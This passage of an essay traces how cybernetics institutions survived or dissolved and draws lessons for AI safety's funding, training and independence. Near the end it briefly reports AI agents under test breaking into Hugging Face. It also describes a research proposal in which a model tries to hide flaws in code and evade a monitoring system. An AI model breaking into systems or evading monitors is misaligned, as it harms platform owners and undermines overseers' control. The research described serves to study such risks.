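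Lyapunov ran a seminar at Moscow University and in 1958 started a serial, *Problems of Cybernetics*. In 1959 the Academy of Sciences created a council on cybernetics under Aksel Berg, an admiral and radio engineer who had been a deputy defence minister. The council coordinated research at other institutions, with sections for mathematics, engineering, economics, biology and linguistics.

The breadth that made American scientists suspicious of cybernetics was an advantage in the Soviet Union. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist backed by the Communist Party, had suppressed genetics, and mathematical economics and structural linguistics were also ideologically risky. A geneticist could describe heredity as the transmission of information and publish with Lyapunov. Berg's council gave researchers in these fields an official reason to work together. This support was likely to be temporary, though.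 After Lysenko fell from power in the mid-1960s, geneticists could call their work genetics again.

Viktor Glushkov's institute in Kyiv had a firmer basis. In 1956 Glushkov, an algebraist, took over Lebedev's old laboratory, which became a computing centre the following year and the Institute of Cybernetics in 1962. His staff designed computers, including the Dnepr, which controlled industrial processes, and the MIR, a small machine for engineers' calculations. They also worked on programming, the theory of automata and methods for finding the best plan under given constraints.

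According to Umpleby, the Soviet government paid generously for cybernetics because some people expected it to provide the theory for running a planned economy. Glushkov took this idea furthest. From 1962 he planned a national computer network, later known by its Russian initials, OGAS. Factories would send figures on output and supplies to regional computing centres, which would combine them for a main centre in Moscow. Planners could then compare results with the plan and correct it much faster than on paper. Thousands of local centres would have had to use compatible machines and report honestly.

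The plan threatened the ministries, which controlled their own information and budgets. The finance minister opposed it, and in 1970 the Politburo declined to approve the full network. Ministries built separate systems instead, many of which could not exchange data. The state could thus support an institute without taking its advice.

Unlike MIT and Illinois, Soviet universities set up regular degree courses in cybernetics. Kyiv University opened a faculty of cybernetics in 1969, and Moscow State University opened a faculty of computational mathematics and cybernetics in 1970. Their students learned programming and applied mathematics, which employers needed whether or not they cared about a universal science of control. Both faculties still exist, though Kyiv's has added computer science to its name.

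Glushkov died in 1982. The academy appointed another mathematician, Volodymyr Mykhalevych, to succeed him and named the institute after Glushkov. The institute is still part of Ukraine's National Academy of Sciences and still has "cybernetics" in its name. Elsewhere, institutes have dropped the word. The Institute of Engineering Cybernetics in Minsk became an institute for informatics in 2002.

### Tübingen

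The Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics grew out of an experiment on beetles. Bernhard Hassenstein, a biologist, and Werner Reichardt, a physicist, wanted to know how an insect detects the direction of movement. They held a beetle still inside a striped cylinder and gave it a light straw globe to grip. As the beetle walked in place, the globe turned beneath it, bringing it to one fork after another. They counted how often it chose left or right to measure how strongly the moving stripes made it turn.

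In 1956 they proposed a circuit that would explain the results. In its simplest form, it compares two neighbouring points in the eye, A and B.

1. The circuit delays the signal from A and multiplies it by the present signal from B.
2. A mirror-image circuit delays the signal from B and multiplies it by the present signal from A.
3. The second product is subtracted from the first.

If a spot of light takes one time step to pass from A to B, and the delay is also one step, the delayed signal from A coincides with the signal from B, and the first product is 1. The second is 0, because the spot has left A by the time the delayed signal from B arrives. The output is +1, and a spot moving the other way gives −1. The circuit also explained why the beetle turned the wrong way when the light brightened at A and then dimmed at B. It should do so if its nervous system multiplies a positive change by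 a negative one.

Reichardt's cybernetic model made the kind of prediction that Bigelow had found lacking in Ashby's homeostat, and it gave later researchers the definite question of which cells do the delaying and multiplying. Reichardt got a research group in Tübingen in 1958 and a separate institute ten years later. The Max Planck Society, funded mostly by the German federal and state governments, paid for permanent staff and laboratories.

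Reichardt died in 1992. The society appointed new directors, who worked on human perception, recordings from monkeys' brains and, later, machine learning. The institute now studies computational neuroscience, perception and brain imaging. "Biological cybernetics" described Reichardt's beetle work exactly, but few people there today would need the term to explain their work. The machine learning director, Bernhard Schölkopf, helped found the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in 2011.

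### The Australian National University

The Australian National University's School of Cybernetics is the main recent attempt to build a university department around cybernetics itself. The university recruited Genevieve Bell, an anthropologist, from the chipmaker Intel in 2017, and she set up an institute that admitted its first master's students in 2019. The school followed in January 2021, and OpenGov Asia reported its official launch in November 2022. It teaches a one-year Master of Applied Cybernetics, which covers the design and governance of systems that combine people, technology and the environment. The school draws more on anthropology, design, history and the arts than on Wiener's mathematics.

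The ANU School of Cybernetics has continued since its founding director, Bell, left in 2024 to run the whole university. Its announcement, *School of Cybernetics announces new Director* (2024), named Katherine Daniell, a researcher on policy and sustainable development, as director for two years. The school's *2025, Five Years in the Wild* (2025) reports that the master's degree passed a review and was accredited for five more years. The first doctoral students submitted their theses in 2025, and two passed their examinations. Hundreds of people, many of them public servants, took short courses.

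Its finances are much weaker. The Hare Report's *Inside cybernetics, ANU-style*, a mid-2026 article based on leaked documents, puts the school's 2023 income from fees, gifts and research grants at A$258,000, less than 4 percent of its costs of about A$7 million. The school had the equivalent of 28.2 full-time students, at a cost of about A$237,000 each. ANU's School of Computing, by contrast, earned A$60 million from about 1,700 students and spent A$35 million.

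The article notes rounding errors in the documents, but they are far too small to matter. Its dropout rate of 30 percent is less reliable. This rate is based on the report that 89 of the 121 people who had enrolled since 2019 had graduated. But the article also reports 23 current students, 15 of whom enrolled that semester. If the 121 include these students, only nine people have dropped out.

Independent figures are scarce. In *Cybernetics marking anomaly concerns, Academic Board*, the journalist Fenwicke (2025) asked ANU for the school's staff and student numbers and the share of students on scholarships. The request lapsed in November 2025 without an answer to these questions. *Inside ANU's School of Cybernetics*, in the student newspaper Woroni, reports that most students held tax-free scholarships of A$34,000, close to the domestic fee of A$37,710, and that 91 percent of grades between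 2019 and 2024 were high distinctions. ANU replied that small cohorts often have higher grades.

The university was meanwhile cutting A$250 million from its costs under its Renew ANU programme. As part of this, the *VC's staff update* proposed renaming the College of Engineering, Computing and Cybernetics as the College of Systems and Society, and the college now has that name. ANU's *FAQs* said the college would meet its 2025 budget target through vacancies, retirements and attrition. Bell resigned as vice-chancellor in September 2025.

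The school shrank but did not close. ANU told a senator that the school had made the largest budget cut of any academic unit in its college and reduced its headcount by about 30 percent. The Hare Report, which counts full-time equivalents, shows a smaller fall, from 38 to 30 between 2023 and September 2025. Academic staff rose from 18 to 22, while other staff fell from 20 to 8. In September 2026 the school was still recruiting for a tenure-track post in emerging technology and social robotics. The advertisement, *Lecturer / Senior Lecturer / Associate Professor*, lists generating "sustainable funding" among the school's aims.

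A former senior academic told The Hare Report that a university may reasonably use profits from popular courses to support a small one it considers important. That is a fair defence, but the school then depends on the goodwill of whoever runs the college, much as cyberneticians once depended on a few officials in Washington.

### Congresses and engineers

Other organizations kept the name "cybernetics" without running a department. The first International Congress on Cybernetics met in Namur, Belgium, in 1956, three years after the last Macy conference. Its organizers founded an international association there the following year and published a journal, *Cybernetica*. Unlike the Macy conferences, the congresses were large and let anyone with a suitable paper speak, and there had been fifteen by 1998. They gave scattered cyberneticians an audience and a place to publish, but members still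 had to earn their salaries elsewhere.

The Systems, Man, and Cybernetics Society is part of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the main professional body for electrical engineers. It formed in the early 1970s, when a group for systems science and cybernetics merged with one for human–machine systems. Umpleby regards it as continuing Wiener's side of cybernetics and says its main concern is systems engineering. Before the merger, the systems science and cybernetics group's journal published the A* search method, one of the best-known results of symbolic AI, although McCarthy had wanted to avoid the name "cybernetics". The society still publishes *IEEE Transactions on Cybernetics*, which includes many papers on neural networks and control. Its members already have a profession, so the society doesn't have to create jobs for them.

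### Why some units lasted

One plausible explanation is that a unit lasted if it taught an employable skill or had the backing of a state.

| Unit | Main work | Regular support | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Control engineering, computing, robotics | University teaching budget | Refilled its chair; closed its degree to new students from 2016 |
| Illinois (BCL) | Experimental machines, theory of cognition | Very little; mostly research grants | Closed by 1976 |
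| San Jose State | Systems courses for many departments | University teaching budget | Outlasted its founder's deanship |
| Kyiv | Computing, applied mathematics | Soviet and then Ukrainian academy | Still open |
| Tübingen | Neuroscience of perception | Max Planck Society | Still open |
| ANU | Design and governance of technology | University subsidy | Open, with fewer staff |

The institutes in Kyiv and Tübingen each had a parent body that paid for permanent posts and expected to replace a director who died, while the BCL had contracts that ended on fixed dates. State backing is too broad a category to explain much, since the American state paid for most of the BCL's work, and Illinois, Reading and ANU are all public universities.

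Teaching employable skills clearly helped Reading and the Soviet faculties, because it attracted students who did not need to believe in cybernetics. It mattered less at Tübingen, which could rely on its research budget. ANU is the hardest case to classify. Its short courses suggest that government departments will pay for some of what it teaches, but its master's degree, unlike a degree in control engineering, does not lead to a recognized occupation. After the school's first five years, it was still unclear whether a university could afford to run one indefinitely.

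The name "cybernetics" came to describe the work at Kyiv and Tübingen less closely, which may have helped the institutes there. It was broad enough for a new director to move from beetles to brain scans, or from automata to software, without founding a new institute. A teaching department has less freedom, because applicants choose a degree partly by its title. Reading stopped offering artificial intelligence as an undergraduate degree in 2016. Its list of postgraduate subjects now includes artificial intelligence again, but not cybernetics.

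## Whether cybernetics failed or dissolved into other fields

Some institutes kept the name "cybernetics" after their research had moved on, while many engineers and neuroscientists went on using its ideas without the name. Whether cybernetics failed therefore depends on whether one means the field or its ideas. The field did badly, at least in the United States. Umpleby wrote in 2015 that no American academic programme covered cybernetics in the broad sense, and that most authors in cybernetics journals, once mainly American, now came from Europe and China. The ideas lasted much better, though it is harder to say how many of them came from cybernetics, and whether anything useful disappeared along with the field.

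### Four lines of descent

Umpleby sorts the founders into four groups by what became of their work.

| Founders | What their work became | Main professional societies |
|---|---|---|
| Turing and von Neumann | Computer science, AI and robotics | Association for Computing Machinery; American Association for Artificial Intelligence |
| Wiener | Control engineering, from thermostats to automated assembly lines | Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers |
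| McCulloch | Second-order cybernetics | American Society for Cybernetics |
| Bateson and Mead | Work in anthropology, psychology and family therapy | American Society for Cybernetics; a group within the International Sociological Association |

The scheme is useful but too simple. Turing described his abstract computer in 1936, seven years before the founding papers of cybernetics, so computer science had at least one other source. McCulloch's model neurons led to today's neural networks at least as directly as to von Foerster's philosophy. The American Society for Cybernetics later expanded the scheme to sort conference papers, and warned that most of the people it listed belonged in several categories. The society put Ashby with Wiener under control systems, but Dupuy counts him among the second-order cyberneticians.

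Tracing later fields back to cybernetics also doesn't show whether they needed it to develop. Engineers used feedback before cybernetics existed, but the theory of neural networks draws heavily on the work of McCulloch and Pitts.

### Feedback before and after Wiener

In 1927 Harold Black, an engineer at Bell Labs, found that he could stop telephone amplifiers from distorting speech by subtracting a small fraction of the output from the input. If the amplifier alone multiplies a signal by A, and the fraction subtracted is b, the whole circuit multiplies the signal by A/(1 + Ab). With A = 100,000 and b = 0.01, that is 99.9. If ageing parts cut A in half, it falls only to 99.8.

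A feedback amplifier can start to howl. In 1932 Black's colleague Harry Nyquist published a test for whether it will. An engineer opens the loop, sends in tones of different frequencies and measures what returns. In the simplest case, the amplifier is stable if every tone that returns exactly in step with the original is also weaker. Wiener's 1948 book contains a version of this test. Engineers thus had the central mathematics of feedback more than a decade before anyone spoke of cybernetics, and their use of it did not depend on Wiener's work.

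Wiener's theory of prediction had a clearer effect. Andrei Kolmogorov had published a similar theory in Moscow in 1941, but Rudolf Kalman started from Wiener's version in developing the method he published in 1960. Suppose a spacecraft's computer predicts a position of 10 km, with an error variance of 4, and an instrument with an error variance of 1 measures 15 km. Kalman's filter moves the prediction 4/(4 + 1), or 80 percent, of the way to the measurement, which gives 14 km. The new estimate has a variance of 0.8, lower than that of either the prediction or the measurement. The computer needs to store only the latest estimate and its variance, not every past measurement, so even the small computers on the Apollo spacecraft could use the method.

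Seager (2011), reviewing Dupuy's *On the Origins of Cognitive Science*, makes the common argument that cybernetics declined because its leaders were arrogant and repeatedly failed to solve real problems. The second criticism applies to Ashby's later machines, but Wiener's mathematics did solve real problems once Kalman had put it into a practical form.

The idea of feedback reached management studies without much help from Wiener. Umpleby and Dent (1999), in *The Origins and Purposes of Several Traditions in Systems Theory and Cybernetics*, describe how Jay Forrester, an engineer at MIT, explained swings in factory production. Orders take time to pass from shops to wholesalers to manufacturers, so a brief disturbance such as the Christmas season can set off cycles that continue long afterwards. A controller that relies on old measurements oscillates for the same reason. Forrester had built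 servomechanisms during the war and could have learned this from other engineers.

### Model neurons and their heirs

In 1943, McCulloch and Pitts had left open the hard problem of what nets with loops can do. The logician Stephen Kleene solved it in 1951 by proving that such nets can recognize exactly the input patterns built from simple signals by joining, choosing between and repeating them. For example, a net can recognize "a 1, then any number of 0s, then another 1". But no fixed net can check whether an arbitrarily long message contains as many 1s as 0s, because it has only a limited number of states for keeping count. Programmers now use Kleene's notation, under the name "regular expressions", to search text.

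Rosenblatt used model neurons to study learning, and the psychologists Rumelhart and McClelland brought networks back into the study of the mind in the 1980s. It is hard to dispute that this work descends from cybernetics, though many researchers who continue it don't know that. In a review of Dupuy's *The Mechanization of the Mind*, Di Paolo (2001) remarks that every biologist knows some version of the story of Darwin, whereas a worrying number of cognitive scientists think of McCulloch and Pitts's 1943 paper as just an early network model.

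Dupuy argues that cybernetics was the true beginning of cognitive science, and that its successors behaved as if it had never existed. The American Society for Cybernetics summarizes him as treating AI and cognitive science as "unfaithfully-derived" from cybernetics. In Di Paolo's account, though, the successors were more ungrateful than unfaithful, because they kept the founders' main assumption, that the mind is a machine that computes, and exaggerated how much their own concepts and methods differed from the founders'.

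The fields that succeeded cybernetics also inherited some unanswered objections. At the Hixon Symposium of 1948, a meeting on the brain and behaviour, the neurophysiologist Karl Lashley criticised McCulloch's model neurons for being inactive until a signal arrived. He said that real brains are always active and that a stimulus only modifies this activity. Gerard thought that chemicals and hormones acting across whole regions might matter as much as single cells. Di Paolo doubts that mainstream cognitive science has fully answered these objections. But they came largely from opponents of McCulloch's approach, so cognitive scientists who overlooked them were repeating a mistake of cybernetics.

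Ashby's homeostat, which adapted by blind trial and error, is a better example of cybernetic work that the field's successors neglected. Di Paolo takes its success to mean that intelligence belongs to the whole system in its surroundings, and that looking for it in the mechanism is like looking for a car's speed under the bonnet. He says cognitive scientists kept looking for intelligent-seeming parts until the dynamical theories of the 1990s. But Ashby's own research had stalled long before then, and it isn't clear that earlier attention would have helped.

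### The historians' verdicts

The historian Ronald Kline calls the episode a "moment", which ended as "information" was becoming the keyword of the age. According to BSLS, he finds that by the 1980s cybernetics had shrunk to the all-purpose adjective "cyber". According to Issues in Science and Technology, Kline thinks the subject faded because its leading figures died and the next generation cared less about it. Those deaths mattered more because universities had not been training successors.

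Kline also suggests that cybernetics suffered partly from its own success, because words such as "feedback" entered ordinary speech. The Los Angeles Review of Books adds that people now mostly use "information" as Wiener did, to mean the message itself, rather than as Shannon did, to mean the range of possible messages a sender could choose from. But people can pick up a word without learning any of the theory behind it, as Lewin did with "feedback".

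Steve Heims thought the main legacy of cybernetics was in the social sciences. In the preface to *The Cybernetics Group* (Heims, 1991), he says he first tried to assess how each participant had advanced their discipline. He gave up, partly because he found much of the social science unconvincing as science. He then studied how elite groups decide what a field considers valuable, and so who gets funded and published. His case for the group's influence therefore doesn't require its ideas to have been correct. That influence was wide. Herbert Simon in economics, George Miller in psychology, Karl Deutsch in political science and Talcott Parsons in sociology all built cybernetic models, though they worked from different versions of cybernetics.

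Pickering thinks the loss was much greater, and treats the British machines and projects as the start of a different kind of science that hardly anyone continued. This view is hard to test because nobody knows what the projects that were never carried out would have achieved.

Michael Jordan, a leading machine learning researcher, gives the most favourable verdict. In a 2018 essay quoted in *On AI vs/as cybernetics*, he wrote that Wiener's intellectual agenda had come to dominate "under the banner of McCarthy's terminology". He associated Wiener's agenda with statistics, pattern recognition, information theory, control theory and operations research, and McCarthy's with logic. He added that this dominance was surely temporary, because fashions in AI change so often. A summary of Cardon, Cointet and Mazières's *Neurons spike back* likewise describes today's machine learning as a revival of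 the adaptive machines of the cybernetic era.

Jordan is right about the methods, but Wiener doesn't deserve all the credit for them. Statisticians had ways of classifying examples in the 1930s, and operations research grew out of military planning. In Issues in Science and Technology, David Auerbach goes further than Jordan, arguing that deep learning's success at the game of Go vindicated Wiener's view of minds as embodied creatures in an environment. Go is a poor example because the winning program had no body, and it combined trained networks with a search through possible moves, a favourite method of the symbolic researchers.

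### Why the systems fields stayed apart

According to Eric Dent, a management scholar, one reason nobody brought these lines back together is that each systems field departed from classical science in its own combination of eight areas: causality, determinism, relationships, holism, environment, self-organization, reflexivity and observation. But Dent (2018), in *Similarities and Differences among the Sub-fields of Cybernetics and Systems Theory*, stresses that the fields share some assumptions less common in other sciences.

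The disagreements grew out of the problems each group started with. During the war, operations researchers asked how large an Atlantic convoy should be. A convoy that covers four times the area has only twice the perimeter, so it needs fewer destroyers for each freighter, but all its ships must travel at the speed of the slowest. The analysts could take the goal as given and look for the best size. Russell Ackoff, who co-wrote the first textbook of operations research, came to emphasize the environment, arguing that an acorn cannot produce an oak without soil, water and light. Von Foerster wanted to study the observer, whom the convoy analysts had no reason to mention. A result that satisfied one group might not have interested the other two.

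Dent's evidence only weakly supports his conclusion. Solving for Pattern's *Eight dimensions of six systems traditions* (2012) explains that he and Umpleby chose one representative book for each of six traditions and checked it for each of the eight dimensions. Other books might have given a different pattern. His argument also explains why the traditions did not merge, but not why cybernetics did so badly on its own. Operations research belonged to the same divided group of traditions, yet Umpleby and Dent themselves describe it as well established in engineering and management schools.

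### Reinvention and its price

According to Umpleby, researchers kept reinventing key ideas because cybernetics lacked degree programmes. He gives the example of the Santa Fe Institute, a complex-systems research centre in New Mexico, whose writers, he says, rarely refer to cybernetics or systems theory.

The Santa Fe Institute has since acknowledged some of this ancestry. Its four-volume collection of 88 works from 1922 to 2000, described in Complexity Digest's *Foundational Papers in Complexity Science* (2024), includes the 1943 paper on purpose by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, with an introduction by Pickering. Stuart Kauffman, later one of the institute's best-known researchers, also wrote about random networks of genes with McCulloch in 1967. At least some of what looks like reinvention was therefore inherited from cybernetics without much acknowledgement. Umpleby doesn't name a result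 that the institute's researchers took years to rediscover, so it is hard to tell how much neglecting cybernetics set them back.

Cosma Shalizi, a statistician who has written on complex systems, gives the clearest statement of the view that cybernetics succeeded by dissolving. In his online notebook on cybernetics, he calls it "a science which seems to have dissolved into the others". He thinks it spread perhaps a dozen useful ideas, but that the features shared by animals, machines and societies were too general to support a separate science. His best example is *Spikes*, a book that uses information theory to study how nerve cells represent the world. He says readers would once have hailed it as a masterpiece of biological cybernetics, but now it is simply good neuroscience.

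Shalizi partly changed his mind in 2021. He had assumed that every field that needed a principle such as "you need an efficacious feedback channel" had already absorbed it, but he now thought this too optimistic. Neuroscientists can learn information theory from their own textbooks, but an official who designs a benefits system may never have learned to ask how the people who can fix its failures will hear about them. The idea that cybernetics succeeded by dissolving into other fields is probably weakest for organizations like benefits agencies, because no single discipline is responsible for teaching the people who run them.

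Citation counts can't easily show whether cybernetics failed or dissolved into other fields. The sociologist Robert Merton described how scientists stop citing an idea once everyone takes it for granted. Wiener's citations could therefore fall whether researchers had absorbed his work or forgotten it. To tell which happened, someone would have to read the later papers and see whether they used his results.

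### The revival of 2025 and 2026

Interest in cybernetics has grown again, mostly among historians, philosophers and designers. The American Society for Cybernetics started a series of #NewMacy meetings in September 2020 by asking why cybernetics could not tame pandemics. Three meetings in 2021 dealt with the harms of AI, such as mistaken arrests, and a fifth meeting in 2022 dealt with how people can become comfortable with constant change. Pangaro and Temizel say the 2021 discussions led to concrete proposals, but their account doesn't describe any.

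The philosopher Yuk Hui edited the 2024 volume *Cybernetics for the 21st Century*, and his introduction, *Why Cybernetics Now?*, invites readers to consider what the subject offers today. Hui wants different places to develop their own kinds of technology, which he calls "technodiversity". The media scholar Lori Emerson took up this idea in *Other Cybernetics for Other AIs*, a talk she gave at "Reenacting Dartmouth" in Austria in September 2025. She looked in early cybernetics for forms of AI that people might have built instead. For example, she found that Ashby had described the brain in 1948 as an acting machine rather than a thinking one. She also noted that Hui says little about cyberneticians other than Wiener, and asked which specific technologies would show what he means.

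The talk is research into the history of cybernetics. To revive the field itself, someone would have to use its theories to build a machine or to predict something that engineers and neuroscientists could not already predict with their own.

Policy writers have borrowed the vocabulary too. *It's Cybernetics All The Way Down* (2026), an essay from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, addresses how to steer something that reacts to being steered, a problem that second-order cyberneticians spent decades on. The essay begins by dating Wiener's proposal of the new science to 1951, but he had published *Cybernetics* in 1948.

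Even some enthusiasts are no longer attached to the name. In his 2025 talk to the Cybernetics Society, Pickering doubted that the existing field could be the centre of the wider movement he wanted. He considered calling the movement "Beyond Cybernetics" or "New Ontologies", and settled for the moment on "Another Future".

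## What the case shows about AI safety's institutions

AI safety is the study of how to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including future systems that might pursue aims their developers did not intend. Like cybernetics, it developed between established subjects. Much of its early discussion took place on internet forums such as LessWrong, and a few wealthy donors funded most of its first organizations. People who want AI safety to last might therefore see the history of cybernetics as a warning that AI safety could also fail to become an established field.

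### The warning

Cybernetics had famous founders, a best-selling book and, for a time, willing patrons, but few universities were obliged to replace a cybernetician who left. AI safety may have the same weakness. Conferences, forums and fellowships bring people together quickly, but nobody has to keep the work going afterwards. The same donors often pay for both today's researchers and the training of their successors, so losing their funding could stop both at once. Technical researchers could then take ordinary jobs in machine learning, much as the Macy conference members went on being mathematicians and psychologists. If a few prominent people also quarrelled or lost interest, no department would have to replace them. The field could decline in this way even if its ideas were right, just as the laboratory at Illinois closed while the idea of feedback kept spreading.

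AI safety already lost one large donor in November 2022, when the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed with the exchange. Jack Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, calls the collapse incredibly damaging, although the foundation supplied only a fairly small part of the money for the causes he discusses. AI safety still grew, from about 400 full-time workers in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025, according to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). But a larger donor had stayed, so this growth is weak evidence of what would happen if that donor left too.

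Nobody seems to have published a detailed comparison of cybernetics and AI safety, so the warning is an inference from two separate histories. The nearest published argument, ANU School of Cybernetics' *Why we need a cybernetic future* (2020), instead treats the Macy conferences as a model of how to build a new field. It credits Mead, Bateson and Wiener with creating the conferences and praises the variety of the participants. But Fremont-Smith arranged the meetings and McCulloch chaired them, and the variety of the participants did not help create academic posts or degrees.

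### Fellowships, degrees and jobs

The clearest difference between AI safety and the Macy conferences, which had no students, is in how AI safety trains newcomers. The best-known programme is MATS (originally ML Alignment & Theory Scholars). Its *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* describes 12 weeks of research in Berkeley or London under an experienced mentor, with a possible extension of 6 to 12 months. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger recalls that his foundation, then called Open Philanthropy, first gave the programme $250,000 in 2019, when it was a side project run by students. Its first cohort had five fellows. By summer 2026, MATS had about 2,200 applicants for roughly 120 places and was moving to three cohorts a year.

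MATS reports that its fellows, more than 500 so far, have co-written over 200 papers. It also reports that of those who finished before 2025, 80 percent work in AI safety or security and 10 percent have co-founded organizations in the field. Berger, who repeats the first figure, discloses that his wife works for the programme. Still, American cybernetics never had a comparable route into paid work.

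The 12-week MATS fellowship does not award a degree, though, and it relies on people who learned mathematics or programming elsewhere. MATS says its alumni have joined academic groups at Berkeley, New York University and MIT, among others. One alumnus, Johannes Treutlein, started a doctorate in computer science at Berkeley and has worked at the AI company Anthropic since 2024. Such students graduate in an established subject, as Murray Babcock did in electrical engineering at the BCL. There are exceptions, such as a doctoral centre for the safety of AI systems that opened at the University of York in 2024. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) proposed that all graduate students in AI do supervised work on public problems, which would spread concern for safety without creating a degree in it.

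Most of the jobs are also outside universities. MATS counted more than 200 alumni at AI companies, Britain's AI Security Institute and non-profit research groups. Berger complains that some people he wants to hire could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at AI companies. Graduates therefore have employers who want their skills, as few cyberneticians did. But a company can close a safety team or move its members to other projects, and it has no duty to teach the subject.

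Government posts are probably more secure. The AI Security Institute is a directorate of the British science ministry, so it can refill a post when someone leaves. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government promised it an extra £120 million in October 2026. Of AI safety's employers, it most resembles the institutes in Kyiv and Tübingen, whose parent bodies paid for permanent staff. But Berger says the British and American institutes struggle to retain people, and a permanent post helps less if companies keep hiring away whoever fills it. The American institute has also changed direction. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety".

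### The largest donor

An *AI safety funder bulletin* from summer 2026 lists 11 donors, and the amounts listed for 2025 add up to roughly $550 million. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, gave about $400 million of that, or a little over 70 percent. Longview Philanthropy came next with $60 million. Coefficient's true share may be higher, because some smaller donors pass on money they received from it. The list also leaves out what governments and AI companies spend on their own researchers.

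The bulletin's forecast that Coefficient will give AI safety $1 billion in 2026 looks too high. According to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, Coefficient is on course to give $2 billion to all causes, about half of it to global health charities. AI safety would have to get all the rest, and Berger warned in March that AI grants might not rise dramatically. The bulletin's rough forecasts for the other donors come to about $780 million. Coefficient's share of the total would fall to about a third if it gave $400 million again, but would still be more than half if it gave $1 billion.

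The BCL shows how dangerous it can be to rely on one kind of patron. Lewars thinks the test is whether anyone else could become an organization's main funder if the current one withdrew, and that in many cases nobody could. He has been in strategy meetings where people asked, "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" He acknowledges that he would gain if the money were spread more widely, since he advises donors and runs his own fund.

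Lewars also gives the main argument against spreading funding across more donors. Suppose each donor has a 5 percent chance of wrongly approving a harmful project. If ten donors decide independently, the chance that at least one approves it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. Lewars replies that donors can compare notes, and that there would probably be fewer than 15 large ones. He adds that a single donor has no peer to talk it out of a mistake. He is probably right that a handful would be better than one, though donors who consult each other closely may come to share the same blind spots.

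### Forums, conferences and agreement

In 2021 Andrus and colleagues noted that AI safety had no independent conference, only workshops and panels at larger AI meetings. Researchers on fairness in machine learning had started the same way but set up their own conference by 2017. AI safety has since begun to catch up, with the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI holding its first conference in Paris in February 2025.

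Forums remained important in the meantime. In the *MATS alumni impact analysis*, a 2024 survey, LessWrong posts were the most common kind of publication, named by 45 percent of respondents. Many fellows also publish through conventional channels. In a 2025 MATS survey, about a third of the 106 alumni from recent cohorts said they had a paper at a leading conference. The share was nearly half among those from the earlier cohorts, who had had more time to publish. People who had done well were probably more likely to respond, so the true figures may be lower.

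Readers on a forum can correct a paper within days. *TASTE*, published in August 2026 by three researchers with ties to Anthropic, tested whether AI models can judge safety research and reported that the models did worse than human researchers. A reader on LessWrong pointed out that the humans had discussed and revised their answers, while the models had not. One of the three researchers agreed that it might be fairer to compare the models with pairs of researchers after a discussion. A journal referee could have made the same point, though more slowly and in private. A journal editor could also have required the researchers to change the comparison, which nobody on a forum can do.

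The test is also the best available evidence on whether AI safety researchers share a standard of good work. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had an AI model write 135 research proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four scoring each one. The four worked alone, then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each person's preferences with those of the other pair, who had not heard that person's arguments.

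| Judgements compared | Agreement between researchers |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| Only those made with strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| The final 92 pairs of proposals, which also required a gap of at least two points | 77% |

The 77 percent figure covers cases that Baig and colleagues selected because the researcher felt sure and saw a large difference. For proposals in general, 53 percent is a better estimate, and guessing would give 50 percent. They found that judgements made with weak or medium confidence stayed near chance even after discussion. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the proposal.

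The result may exaggerate the disagreement. The researchers had about ten minutes for each proposal, including the discussion, and some had been in the field for only six months. One model wrote all the proposals, so many may have been of similar quality. Reviewers in established sciences often disagree too. But a donor choosing between two proposals would want the experts to agree more than they did here.

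They probably agree more about how to answer a question than about which questions matter. One of the proposals asked whether an AI model can evade a monitoring system more easily if it can observe that system. A researcher would give the attacking model varying amounts of information, ask it to hide flaws in code, and measure how often it escaped detection. Another laboratory could run the same programs and check the result, whereas work on von Foerster's analogue machines was much harder to repeat.

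Much of AI safety concerns systems that do not yet exist, which limits what researchers can measure. Bigelow asked Ashby what the homeostat was a replica of, and a sceptic could ask the same about a model that researchers have instructed to misbehave. Such a model may or may not resemble a future system that misbehaves without being instructed to.

### Dependence on the companies

The history of cybernetics offers little guidance on one of AI safety's largest risks, AI companies' conflict of interest. The Air Force had no stake in how many objects the Numarete counted, but AI companies have a large stake in whether outsiders find their models dangerous. The companies also control access to the most advanced models and employ many of the people who study those models.

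In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, and TNW reports that three of their researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. Redwood could take part because it had funding from other sources, including a $36.6 million grant from Coefficient. But the investigation still depended on OpenAI letting them in.

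Even that independence may shrink. Coefficient's money has come mostly from the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, but much of the new funding will come from shares in AI companies. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees hold about $370 billion for philanthropy. If they gave away a tenth of that each year, all causes together would receive $37 billion. The bulletin's forecasts for 2026 already include $250 million for AI safety from the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI. Such donors would shift some of the field's dependence from Coefficient to the AI companies.

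TNW argues that a fall in the companies' share prices would reduce funding for scrutiny just when scrutiny mattered more. The loss of funding is plausible, but whether scrutiny would matter more depends on how the companies responded. They might cut their own safety teams, which would make outside scrutiny more necessary, but they might also build new models more slowly, which would make it less so.

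### Would absorption be a success?

AI safety could also disappear as a separate field because it succeeded. Engineers learn to prevent fires and collapses as part of their ordinary training, and machine learning engineers could learn to make AI systems safe in the same way. If every laboratory tested its models thoroughly, it would hardly matter whether anyone had the title "AI safety researcher". On this view, cybernetics is an encouraging case, because it arguably succeeded by being absorbed into other fields.

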